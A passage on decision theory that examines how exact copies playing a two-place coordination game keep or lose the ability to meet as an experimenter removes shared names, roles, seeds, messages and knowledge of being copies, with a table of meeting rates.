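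If the argument is right, the claim that B's choice doesn't depend on A's reasoning is only a statement about someone's beliefs. An experimenter can't observe what B would have done in an impossible case, but can change what the players receive and see whether they still meet.

### Removing the clues one at a time

Suppose A and B are exact copies who play once for payoffs of 2 and 1. At first, they share names for the places, know their roles, have the same seed, can exchange messages and know that they are copies. An experimenter can take each of these away. Hiding the roles here means removing only the names "A" and "B", so each player still knows which place they prefer.

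If the experimenter shuffles the names of the places separately for each player, each shuffle works like a private coin toss. If both copies then follow the rule "take the first place on my list", they would meet half the time, even with the same seed. To leave identical copies with no way to meet, the experimenter has to remove the names, so that the copies know the places only as "mine" and "the other's".

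The table gives the meeting rates for some rules that the copies could share.

| Intervention | What still lets the players meet | Meeting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the names of the places | Their roles: "A insists, B yields" | 100% |
| Hide the roles | The names of the places: "go to Opera" | 100% |
| Give them separate seeds | Any shared rule that doesn't randomise, such as "go to Opera" | 100% |
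| Block messages | The same rule, already in their code | 100% |
| Conceal that the other is a copy | The same rule, if they still follow it | 100%, or 0% if each expects the other to pick at random and so insists |
| Remove the names of the places and hide the roles, with the same seed | Nothing | 0% |
| The same, but with separate seeds and messages | Exchanging random numbers | 94% with three bits each, and closer to 100% with more |
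| All five of the single interventions | Separate coin tosses | 50% with fair coins, 44% with the equilibrium rule |
| All five, on a second evening | What happened on the first evening | 75% with fair coins, if they repeat a success |

None of these interventions hides the payoffs. If one place has a larger product of payoffs than the other, copies could go there and meet every time, even after all five interventions. The experimenter would have to change the game to remove that clue.
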